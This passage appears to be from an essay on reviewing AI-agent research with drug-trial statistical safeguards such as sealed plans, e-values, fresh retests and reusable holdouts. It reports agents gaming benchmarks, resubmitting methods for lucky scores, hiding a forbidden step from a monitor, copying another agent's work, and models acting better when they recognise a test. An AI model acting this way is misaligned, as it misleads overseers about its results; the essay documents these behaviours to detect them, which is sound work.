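Some runs crash and some answers make no sense, so a study may need to exclude them. The plan should define a failed run without reference to the score. Otherwise, an agent could see which runs scored badly, call them "unstable" and drop them.

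**The stopping rule.** Fixing the number of runs is the simplest choice and usually the most sensitive. If the agent needs to check the results as they come in, it can use e-values, which work like a bet against the claim that there is no effect. The agent starts with $1 and multiplies its stake by the e-value from each new batch of data. If there is no effect, the chance that the stake ever reaches $40 is at most one in 40. The agent can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches $40 and keep the false-positive rate within 2.5%. One way to get an e-value is to divide 0.5 by the square root of the p-value. Batches with p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01 multiply the stake by 5, 2.5 and 5, which brings it to $62.50 after the third batch. A test planned for two batches would have succeeded after the second, so being able to stop early makes the test somewhat less sensitive.

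The plan should also limit side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its confidence interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the untrained model's. On a 200-question test, a model that fell from 60% to 54% would pass, and on a shorter test even larger drops would pass. The plan should instead set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say three points, and require the interval to rule out anything larger, as in trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one.

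Preregistration is still uncommon in AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that workshops on it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, attracted few submissions. Some economists think preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies, correctly, that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a result. But the economists have identified a real weakness, because a researcher can run the whole experiment in secret and register it afterwards. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to declare that data collection hasn't begun, but a dishonest researcher can sign a false declaration.

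### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

In June 2026 Thomas and colleagues proposed a way to rule out such secret trials. The researcher uses current models to choose the prompts and settings, registers the plan with a list of model families that would qualify, and runs the test on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Nobody outside the developer could have tried the experiment on that model beforehand. The rule for choosing the model has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, and the plan has to specify how many unusable answers would disqualify a model.

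To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues took the part of a researcher who wants a false result. They used 11 configurations, which differed in their prompts, randomness settings or number of items per prompt, on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. There were two tasks:

- The model sorted 100 peer reviews from 2020 into human-written and AI-written. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true AI share should be zero. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% as AI.
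- The model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. A hack needed the model to choose the second day at least 53% of the time.

They then checked whether each successful hack would have worked again on the next model. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the individual results they published.

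| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |
| Worked again on the next model | 26% | 27% |
| All usable results that counted as hacks | 12% | 24% |

They also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

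The food-diary result is less impressive than it looks. A configuration that had produced a hack was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next model (27% against 24%). With 100 pairs and no real effect, the result would be 53% or higher about 31% of the time. Most of these hacks were therefore probably due to chance, and retesting the same model on new diaries might have removed them just as well. Thomas and colleagues did not test that alternative on false effects. In the peer-review task, however, hacks recurred at more than twice the overall rate, so some configurations do seem to mislead one model after another.

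The protection stayed at 60% or more when the researcher picked the most promising configuration, and at 50% or more with a single provider's models, though some of those groups were small. Waiting for a new model, which would have taken about two weeks on average, did not noticeably reduce the chance of detecting a real effect.

A researcher could still register several plans in secret and reveal only the one that worked. If each hack has a 27% chance of working again, independently of the others, registering five gives a 79% chance that at least one will. Some registries block near-duplicate plans or make plans public after a delay. A reviewer should ask for the full list of plans the researcher registered.

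Both tasks were yes-or-no judgements on 100 items, and neither involved training a model. A test of a training method can also be registered for the next open model, but a failure there would be harder to interpret. The method may really have reduced deception in the old model but not in the new one, in which case the reviewer should narrow the claim rather than reject it.

### Accounting for every run

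The reviewer then checks that the run record is complete, much as an FDA statistician accounts for every randomised patient. An agent may be able to edit its own log, so a log kept by the computer system that runs the experiments is safer. The reviewer can also check the log against billing records. If these show 100 hours of computing time and the listed runs add up to only 60, the reviewer needs an explanation for the other 40.

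Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent sessions and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Most cases fell into three groups, each of which leaves a different trace:

- Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Identical code appears twice in the record.
- Some built training data to imitate the benchmark. The reviewer can compare the training examples with the test questions.
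- Some hid a forbidden step from the automated monitor that approved their code. The code and its written description disagree.

Chen and colleagues also had each agent write a short paper on its method before training, and froze the text until the results were in. This prevents the agent from inventing a better rationale later. But the monitor that compared each paper with the code was an AI model, and the 2.4% figure excludes cheating that no monitor noticed.

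Runs can also contaminate one another. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, one agent read another's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. Agreement between two agents normally strengthens a claim, but not if one copied the other. The paper recommends giving each run a fresh copy of the project and no access to earlier logs, because telling an agent not to look is not enough.

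### Recomputing the result, then repeating the experiment

The reviewer starts by recomputing the result, since this takes few resources. They score the model's saved answers again and compare the total with the agent's. A mismatch points to an error or a missing step, but a match shows only that the agent calculated correctly, as FDA found with Capricor's p-value. To test the claim itself, the reviewer has to train new models with new seeds and ask them new questions.

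Suppose an agent tries 1,000 ideas for reducing deception, of which 20 are good. Each test passes a good idea 80% of the time and a useless one 2.5% of the time.

| | Good ideas | Useless ideas | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried | 20 | 980 | |
| Passed the first test | 16 | 24.5 | 60% |
| Passed a second, fresh test | 12.8 | 0.6 | 5% |

After one test, most of the apparent discoveries are false. Testing about 40 ideas again removes nearly all the false ones, but also about three good ones. The two-trial rule for drugs uses the same arithmetic, but there are far more useless candidates here.

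The calculation assumes that luck in the second test is independent of luck in the first. If the agent reuses the same questions, the two are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, about 11 of the 24.5 useless ideas would pass again instead of 0.6.

A bug shared by every test is worse. Suppose the scoring program counts evasive answers as honest, and five of the useless ideas make the model evasive. Those five pass every test that uses the program. After two tests, 12.8 good ideas and 5.6 useless ones remain, so 30% of the passes are false. A third test with the same program removes another 2.6 good ideas and almost no useless ones, which raises the false share to 33%.

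*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) predicts that such shared errors will be common when AI agents do the research, because copies of one model share weights and training. It gives the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the name may realise it is being tested and behave better, and every repeat that uses the file has the same problem. The second test should therefore use different questions, separately written scoring code, and preferably a judge from another model family. If the effect disappears when only the judge changes, the reviewer has probably found the fault.

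Sometimes there is no sealed plan and no fresh data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, offer a fallback that uses something no human analyst could provide: the reviewer can reset the agent and run it again. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They then rerun the agent itself on some samples where that analysis looks at least as good as the original result and some where it looks worse, and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If p is the reported p-value, and a and b are the shares of good-looking and worse-looking samples on which the agent makes the same choice, then

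corrected p = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.01, and it makes the same choice on 30% of the good-looking samples but only 3% of the others. The corrected p-value is then 0.09.

Gunsilius and colleagues tested this correction on simulated trials of a job programme, asking an agent for one compelling finding. When the programme had no effect, the agent reported a significant result in 97 of 99 trials, and the correction reduced that to 5%. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of trials, compared with 67.9% for the agent's chosen analysis run on new data and 78.8% for a test fixed in advance. The correction can also take hundreds of repeat runs, and it depends on the agent describing its analysis honestly and making similar choices on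 smaller samples. Sealing a plan or collecting new data is better where either is possible.

### Tabulating the defensible analyses

Suppose the deception result holds when the test is repeated. The reviewer asks the old and new models 1,000 questions each. The old model lies 400 times, answers honestly 400 times and refuses 200 times. The new one lies 300 times, answers honestly 300 times and refuses 400 times.

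| Measure | Old training | New training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies as a share of all questions | 40% | 30% | 10 points better |
| Lies as a share of answers given | 50% | 50% | none |
| Honest answers as a share of all questions | 40% | 30% | 10 points worse |

All three measures are reasonable. Refusals raise the same problem as the steroid cream in the skin trial, and the plan should have specified how to count them. The reviewer reports the planned measure first and the others beside it, then does the same for the choice of judge, baseline and exclusions. FDA's table for HOPE-3 is a good example because it let readers see which choice changed the result.

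Three ways to count refusals, two judges, two baselines and three exclusion rules give 36 possible analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) use AI agents to explore much larger sets. They first showed how easily an agent can find an analysis that suits a belief. They chose four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. For each question, they gave 20 agents one belief and 20 agents the opposing belief, with the same data and the same instruction to be rigorous. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

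The agents' conclusions followed their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two camps was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that there was no relationship to find. A different AI model reviewed summaries of the 160 reports and passed 137. In a sample of 40, at least two of three human experts passed 31, though the experts often disagreed. A reviewer who checks only whether the reported method is sound will therefore miss most of this effect.

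Alizadeh and colleagues, in the study described earlier, found that a stated belief barely changed their agents' estimates. Miao and colleagues may have found a larger effect because their agents searched for longer. In the first round, their two camps also got nearly identical results, but the results diverged as each agent used its earlier results to choose the next models.

Their remedy, the Agentic Bootstrap, asks how unusual the reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run:

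1. A language model writes opposing and neutral personas for the question.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data and log every model they fit.
3. A reviewing agent removes analyses with major errors.
4. The reviewer finds the share of remaining results at least as high as the reported one and the share at least as low, and doubles the smaller share. This is the m-value.

If 200 analyses of the deception data remain and six show a reduction of at least the reported 10 points, the m-value is 2 × 6 ÷ 200, or 0.06. An m-value measures how unusual the analysis is with the data held fixed, whereas a p-value treats the analysis as fixed.

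On the immigration question, 4,392 of more than 6,000 analyses survived, at a total cost of about $100. Of these, 71% pointed to lower support for welfare. The range covering the middle 95% of the estimates was 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's own confidence interval, so the choice of method mattered more than chance in sampling. Miao and colleagues then compared 897 analyses by 42 human teams with the agents' analyses. If the human analyses had been typical, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

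Miao and colleagues attribute the excess to selective reporting. That is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and an unusual method can produce an unusual answer without selective reporting. A low m-value is a reason to ask why the researcher chose that analysis, and there may be a good reason. For example, if only a few agents noticed that refusals had doubled, their analyses could be the best in the set. Nor does a high m-value guarantee that an analysis is sound, since most of the agents may have made the same mistake. The result also depends on the personas and the agents, though rebuilding the set with a different model put the human analyses in nearly the same order.

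Miao and colleagues suggest extending the method to evaluations of AI models but have not done so. Until someone does, a reviewer should treat the m-value as a supplement to the table and always report the middle of the distribution beside the headline figure.

### Trying to break the claim

Every analysis in such a table uses the same experiment, so the table can't reveal a fault in the experiment itself. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, April 2026) argues that this is the main weakness of research by AI agents. Failed tests quickly eliminate bad programs when an agent writes software, but when it analyses a fixed data set, more work mostly produces more plausible explanations, which only a new experiment can rule out. Fa and Culjak want every claim to come with the agent's best attempt to refute it. Authors would submit a package that runs, and reviewers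 would have their own agents try to refute the main claim. Researchers have always known that they should try to refute their own claims but seldom had the time, and with agents the attempts take almost no effort.

The paper's demonstration is weaker than its argument. The researchers gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed and the other to find no link. The first agent reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second reported an increase of 0.0005 points per unit (p = 0.855), or 0.005 points per 10 units. Its confidence interval per 10 units runs from −0.050 to 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate, so the two results are compatible. The second agent found no link by using a less precise analysis, a tactic that is useful for reviewers to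 know about.

Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system by Kexin Huang and colleagues that designs a series of tests meant to refute a hypothesis and combines the results with e-values. It matched experts with PhD-level training and was much faster. But it works only on existing databases, and Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments too. This is hard in biology, where someone has to run a laboratory, but much easier in AI research, where a reviewer with the code and enough computing power can run the experiment directly.

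For the deception claim, the reviewer would list other explanations and design an experiment for each:

- The model may have forgotten the facts, so that its false statements no longer count as lies. Ask the same questions without pressure.
- It may recognise the test. Put the questions into ordinary work tasks and remove revealing file names.
- The judge may prefer its new style. Have people score a sample without knowing which model wrote which answer.
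- Any extra training may have the same effect. Compare it with the model trained on neutral text.

The reviewer also needs a sealed plan. Without one, a true claim is likely to fail one of many checks by chance, and a model told to be a harsh critic may reject a sound result, as Balani and Panda found. The plan should specify which result would count against the claim and require enough data to detect it.

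### Ruling on what may be claimed

The FDA can approve a drug for a narrower use than the sponsor proposed, so it seldom has to accept or reject everything the sponsor says. A reviewer of AI research can likewise accept a claim with narrower wording.

| What the reviewer has found | What the agent may claim |
|---|---|
| The best of many runs, with no fresh test | The method is worth testing |
| A sealed test succeeded on one model and one benchmark | It reduced lying on that benchmark in that model |
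| The result also held with new seeds, new questions, another judge and other models, and survived the attempts to break it | It reduces lying under pressure in models like these |
| A sealed test failed, and the confidence interval rules out any useful effect | It does not usefully reduce lying in this setting |
| A sealed test failed, and the interval is wide | Nothing yet |
| Runs are missing from the record | Nothing until the agent accounts for them |

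People are most likely to resent the last two rows, because an agent may have done a lot of good work and still have nothing to claim. The wide interval matters particularly when an agent reports that a safety method doesn't work. If the effect could be anything from a 2-point increase in lying to a 9-point decrease, dropping the method would be premature.

Chen and colleagues reached most of the table's third row. They tested their chosen methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. They don't claim to have made the models safe in general, and no row would support that claim. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, researchers can't put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. Rerunning a test can't settle how well it predicts the behaviour that matters, so researchers have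 to judge that themselves.

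## What depends on slow trials with settled endpoints

The FDA's statisticians benefit from four conditions that nobody designed. Patients take months to improve or decline, everyone agrees on what counts as a death, a trial has many patients, and only a few dozen novel drugs win approval each year. Research by AI agents usually lacks all four, and it also reuses the same test data far more than drug research does. Only some of these gaps can be filled well.

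### Showing that the plan came first

Capricor finished its original HOPE-3 plan 27 days into the trial, before any follow-up results were due. In that time, one of Chen and colleagues' agents could train almost 1,300 small models, one after another, so the date on an agent's plan is much weaker evidence that the plan was written before any results were seen.

But the date on a plan is only indirect evidence of what the people who wrote it could have known. With an AI agent, a reviewer can control this directly by withholding the test data until the agent's plan is final.

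*SoL-Pi* (2026) describes a research loop built this way, which looks for ways to make AI agents use fewer tokens. The researchers freeze both the candidate and the rule for accepting it, then test the candidate on a benchmark not used in the search. If it fails, they reject it and feed nothing back into the loop. People will be tempted to break that last rule because a failure usually suggests an improvement, but anyone who makes that improvement needs a new benchmark to test it.

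A loop can also keep a record that the agent can't rewrite. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), agents studied how simulated four-legged robots find their way. Each experiment had a permanent card that recorded the agent's prediction alongside the outcome. The agents refuted about three-quarters of their own hypotheses. This is encouraging because an agent that revised its predictions after seeing the results would seldom be wrong. But every version of the loop used the cards, so the study can't show that they were the reason. An agent could also run a pilot elsewhere without it appearing on a card.

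Pilots are often legitimate, and Vaccaro allows for them with a staged plan. For example, the researcher might commit in advance to using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90% and to providing more context if it falls below 20%.

Withholding data from the agent works only if the agent can't produce the data itself. If the experiment consists of prompting a public model, the agent can repeat it in private as often as it likes. The reviewer then has to write new questions after the agent seals the plan, or wait for an unreleased model, as Thomas and colleagues proposed.

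### Measures that people dispute

The COPERNICUS investigators counted deaths, as Packer and colleagues had five years earlier, so doctors could compare the results directly. Some drug endpoints are less firm. The FDA lost confidence in triglycerides as a surrogate, and its use of amyloid to approve aducanumab caused a long argument. But researchers can eventually check a surrogate against deaths or memory loss.

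Deception by an AI model has no equivalent check, because a false statement counts as a lie only if the model knows it is false. Researchers can try to find out what the model knows by asking the same question without pressure, but *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) points out that they can't assume it answers honestly then either. If it gives the same false answer both times, the test records no deception. As a partial remedy, the paper asks each question both directly and in a logically reversed form. A model that tends to agree will say yes to both, which helps to distinguish agreeableness from a consistent slant.

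Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) asks whether a model that plays a deceptive character is being deceptive. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations each, the old model makes 100 false statements, 60 of them in character, and the new model makes 60, 20 of them in character. If role-play counts, deception has fallen by 40%. If it doesn't, both models made 40 deceptive statements, so the training did not reduce deception.

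Even an agreed measure can stop being useful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines 60 benchmarks for language models and treats one as saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Keeping the test questions private helped little, which makes sense because secrecy prevents cheating but doesn't stop models from getting better.

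*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that easy questions are the first to stop distinguishing between models. Suppose a new model answers 60% of 1,000 questions correctly and the old one 50%. The gap is about 4.5 standard errors, far more than chance would produce. Some years later, every good model answers the same 900 questions correctly, and only the other 100 still separate them. If the next model gets 60 of those right and its predecessor 50, the gap is 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

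The best substitute for a settled endpoint is to count events that need little interpretation, such as an agent editing a file it was told to leave alone or reporting a score that doesn't match the log. Like deaths in a drug trial, these events are easier to agree on than "honesty", but they are so narrow that an agent could pass every such test and still mislead people in its prose. For broader claims, researchers can publish results under each rival definition. When they replace test questions that are no longer useful, they can run older models on the new ones to keep scores comparable. None of these methods settles what deception is, and a settled endpoint is the hardest of the conditions to replace.

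### One training run is like one patient

Suppose a developer trains one large model with a new method and one with the old, and the new method makes no difference. The new model will still come out ahead half the time. Testing the two models on 100,000 questions measures them very precisely, but it doesn't show what the method would do in another training run.

If two methods are equally good and each is run three times, all the new models will beat all the old ones by luck one time in 20. With four runs of each, the chance falls to one in 70, so four is the smallest number of runs per method that could meet a one-sided threshold of 0.025 on ranking alone. A developer can afford eight runs of a small model but is unlikely to train eight frontier models to check one claim.

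The variation between runs is large enough to matter. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 mostly small models to measure how much researchers gain by adjusting their training settings on the test data, which textbooks forbid. In 20 of 24 combinations of model and task, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeats of the same experiment.

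Questions can also be less independent than they look. If someone writes 1,000 questions from 50 templates, and answers within a template have a correlation of 0.3, the test provides about as much information as 150 independent questions.

The simplest substitute is a narrower claim, such as "this model lies less often than that one," which requires many independent questions but only one run of each model. Such a claim is more useful than its equivalent in medicine, because a developer may release that model to millions of people. To support a claim about the method, researchers can run many small models and a few larger ones, as Chen and colleagues did, but they must still assume that the result applies to a frontier model.

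### Too many claims to review each one

The FDA approved about 35 novel drugs a year from 2011 to 2015 and can review every application closely. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' agents tried about 1,500 methods in one study. Human reviewers are already struggling with the volume of papers. In a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman notes that one machine learning journal used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19.

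A reviewer who can't check every claim can check a random sample. If 1% of claims are flawed, the probability that a sample of n claims misses all the flawed ones is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of claims, so 299 is enough for 10,000 claims or a million.

A reviewer has to sample more claims if the check itself misses some flaws. The table shows how many claims the reviewer must sample for a 95% chance of catching at least one flawed claim. The middle column uses the rate at which Luo and colleagues' AI auditor caught faults when it had the logs and code.

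| Share of claims that are flawed | Check catches every flaw | Check catches 78% | Check catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 76 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 383 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,840 | 5,990 |

If 1% of a sample of 383 were flawed, that auditor, with its false-alarm rate of 30%, would raise about 114 false alarms and catch three real flaws, and somebody would have to investigate them all.

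Sampling also misses most flaws. If 100 of 10,000 claims are flawed, a sample of 299 will contain about three of them. If a reliable check finds no flaws in the sample, the reviewer can say with reasonable confidence that under 1% of all the claims are flawed, but can't vouch for any claim outside the sample. A claim that will decide whether a developer releases a model therefore needs its own full review.

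The calculation assumes that the check misses flaws at random. An auditor that can't recognise some kind of flaw will miss it every time, however large the sample. But agents that share code also share mistakes, so if all 100 flawed claims used one faulty scoring program, a reviewer who traces the first flaw to its source can find the other 99.

### Reusing the same test data

Each drug trial recruits new patients, while AI researchers may use the same benchmark for years. *MAGNET* (2026) describes an automated system that uses one set of test data to find a model's errors, choose the next version and decide when to stop. The paper acknowledges the risk of reusing the data this way and recommends keeping separate data for the final report. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) points out that such a system can change its hypothesis, its code and even its training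 data in response to one score.

Researchers call the study of this problem adaptive data analysis. An analysis is adaptive when earlier answers from a data set influence which question the analyst asks next. Bonferroni's method needs a list of tests fixed in advance, but in an adaptive analysis the list depends on the data. If someone fixes 1,000 methods in advance, about 2,100 test examples are enough to estimate the accuracy of every one to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If each method depends on the last result, the safe approach is to test each one on a fresh set, which takes about 2.1 million examples in total. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, looked for ways to use fewer examples.

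A year later, the same group demonstrated the danger with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, which the analyst keeps back for testing. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest by majority vote. The resulting classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout examples.

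Each chosen attribute leans the right way in the holdout by about 0.015 standard deviations, purely by luck. Over 500 attributes, the leans add up to 7.6, while the noise grows only with the square root of 500, to 22.4. At that ratio, the combined prediction is right 63% of the time. Picking the best of 10,000 useless methods on the same holdout would have gained only about two points, so combining many lucky findings inflates accuracy far more than choosing one.

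Their remedy is a reusable holdout, a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the data:

1. The agent develops a method on the training data, which it can see in full, and submits the method.
2. The program works out the method's accuracy on both the training data and the holdout.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a margin, such as four points, the program returns the training figure. The agent learns only that the two roughly agree.
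4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout figure with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the margin. The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics so that no single record affects them much. If no single test example affects the answers much, an agent can't use the answers to fit its method to those particular examples. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false gain. When 20 of the attributes did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good method.

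The reusable holdout guarantees, with high probability, that every answer is within a chosen distance of the truth until the budget runs out, however the agent picks its questions. The required holdout size grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of questions, but the constants are very large. For 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the formula in the proof requires about 70 million examples, more than 30 times as many as using fresh data for every question. The reusable holdout needs less data only beyond roughly 30,000 questions. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and did not intend the proven ones for direct use.

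The guarantee also requires the examples to be independent draws from one source, so it covers more questions of the same kind but not the situations a model will meet after release. The agent must have no other access to the holdout, including through its own training data. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed under a standard assumption that no efficient method can give valid answers to more than about n³ adaptive questions from n examples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this to about n². With 1,000 examples, n² is still a million questions, so the budget and the constants will usually matter sooner.

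### How much harm reuse does in practice

Ordinary reuse of evaluation data seems to do less damage than it could in theory. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude agents eight machine learning tasks and up to several hundred attempts at each. Scores on the reused data stayed close to scores on untouched data throughout.

The agents did just as well when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. This restriction also limits how far the final score can be from the truth. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, an agent can receive at most 14 million different sequences of answers, so it can produce at most that many final models. With 5,000 test examples, correcting for 14 million tests guarantees that the score is within 4.7 points of the truth. On a safety test with 200 questions, the margin would be 23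 points in each direction, which is too wide to be useful.

Bertran and colleagues then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. The researchers also had a fresh agent try to reproduce each result from the training data and a description of at most 128 tokens. It failed at all 38 of those checkpoints but at only 6 of the other 64. A reviewer can use the same test, because a method that really works is usually easy to describe.

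Fregonara and colleagues are also not very worried about researchers choosing settings by the test data. On two image tasks, this led to exactly the same choice as the proper method in over 40% of runs, and the ranking of models barely changed when everyone did it. They want researchers to admit the practice openly. But their experiments mostly compared 30 settings at a time, while an agent can rewrite the whole method. A researcher who tunes on the test data also still has an unfair advantage over one who doesn't.

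The reassuring results also come mainly from tests with a single score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to choose which ones to merge. When the leaderboard showed only new records on one overall score, the merged system falsely ranked first in 49% of trials on average. When it showed task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks, the figure was 95%. They do not establish how often this problem occurs in ordinary development. A sensible precaution is to show a searching agent one combined score and give the task-by-task results only to the reviewer.

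For most AI research, writing new questions is a better substitute than reusing old ones. The reusable holdout is more attractive when examples are scarce, for instance when a specialist has to label each one.

### When repeating an experiment takes minutes

Small AI experiments are much easier to repeat than drug trials. A reviewer can repeat one in an afternoon, while a second pivotal trial costs tens of millions of dollars, which is partly why FDA stopped asking for one by default. Each fresh test at a threshold of 0.025 removes, on average, 39 of every 40 useless ideas, so a million useless ideas fall to 25,000 after one test, 625 after two, about 16 after three and fewer than one after four. The reviewer therefore needs only a few more tests even when the agent has searched very widely.

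Vaccaro disagrees with researchers who conclude that publishing the code is enough, since anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro argues that rerunning the final version reproduces a lucky result as faithfully as a real one, and that busy reviewers seldom try the alternatives. This argument holds for rerunning the same code on the same questions, but it is weaker against new tests, provided that somebody has the job of running them.

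Repeating tests has drawbacks even when it is quick. A good idea that passes each test 80% of the time will pass all four of four tests only 41% of the time, so the tests should be large. Repetition also won't catch a bug that every test shares. And some AI experiments are slow or expensive, such as training a frontier model or finding out how a year of using a chatbot affects people. These are much like drug trials, and for them a dated plan becomes good evidence again.

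### Whether a sealed plan is a sign of good research

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects to a different use of these methods. Many proposed AI reviewers would score papers on whether the authors registered a plan, whether the result replicates and whether it survives other analyses. Hullman accepts automated checks for fake citations or missing code but thinks it a mistake to treat the other signals as general measures of quality:

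- A false result can replicate reliably. If test answers leaked into the training data, every repeat will show the same gain.
- The share of alternative analyses that agree with a claim is not the probability that it is true, because nobody drew those analyses at random from a defined population.
- Using data twice doesn't by itself invalidate a conclusion. The error rate has to account for how the analyst chose the test, and a reusable holdout is one way to do that without a registered plan.
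- Authors will work on whatever earns points, and may neglect theory, better measures and open-ended exploration.

In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo defends error control and holds that a claim is unwarranted if little or nothing has been done to find its flaws. A developer who searches through enough personal characteristics can find a respectable explanation for almost any decision an AI system makes about someone, so finding one is no evidence that the system used it. Likewise, Gunsilius and colleagues' agent nearly always found a significant benefit in a useless job programme, so a significant result from that agent is almost no evidence of a benefit, however small the p-value.

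Hullman and Mayo disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Mayo also accepts that searching through data can be harmless, as when police compare a sample with a whole DNA database, because they already know that someone left the sample. For both, the question is how often the whole procedure would lead to a false claim. A sealed plan is a simple way to keep that rate known. It is very useful to a reviewer deciding whether one stated effect is real, but much less useful for judging whether the research was worth doing.

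Hullman's warning about incentives applies to anyone who makes plans mandatory. An FDA statistician reads the sponsor's plan and holds the sponsor to it. By contrast, in an analysis of 201 journal articles that Hullman cites, only 14% had a review that mentioned looking at the registered plan.

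## Who could review AI research, and with what powers

A registered plan does little good unless somebody compares it with the results and can act on a mismatch. FDA's statisticians can do both because a sponsor can't sell its drug without FDA's approval, has to hand over its data to get a decision, and doesn't employ the people who check the data.

### Where FDA's power comes from

Until 1938 the American government could remove a bad drug only once it was on sale. Since a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, including children, companies have had to apply to the FDA before selling a drug.

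The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which draws on a workshop of specialists in drugs and AI, attributes most of FDA's power to its control over whether drugs can be sold. Once a drug is on the market, FDA has much less influence over the company. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) cites a count of the follow-up studies that sponsors promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the sponsors had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments.

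Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of FDA's drug regulation, and Carson Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The testing requirement and the power to approve strengthen each other. Companies follow FDA's rules on testing because it will base its decision on the results. Most also have other drugs in development, so they have reason to stay on good terms with FDA even when their present products sell well.

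FDA's statisticians work for the government, so a drug's sponsor can't dismiss them, though their superiors can overrule them. Their independence is still incomplete, because fees from drug companies have funded much of the reviewing since a 1992 law. AI Now accepts that the fees pay for enough reviewers, but objects that FDA has to submit its budgets regularly to the companies that pay, which gives them leverage. Even so, a sponsor can't choose its reviewer, and it owes the fee whether or not FDA approves the drug.

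### What AI research lacks

AI research has no full equivalent of any of these. The FDA's control begins when a company wants to market a drug, but an AI company can use an agent's finding without selling anything. In response to the finding, it might train its next model differently, loosen a safeguard or abandon a line of safety research.

Outsiders may not know that an experiment took place. Every drug under study in the United States must be registered with the FDA, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI developers' documentation is patchy and that some internal tests may leave no detailed record. Regulators could detect the largest training runs from the computing power they use, but not half-hour runs on small models like those in Chen and colleagues' study.

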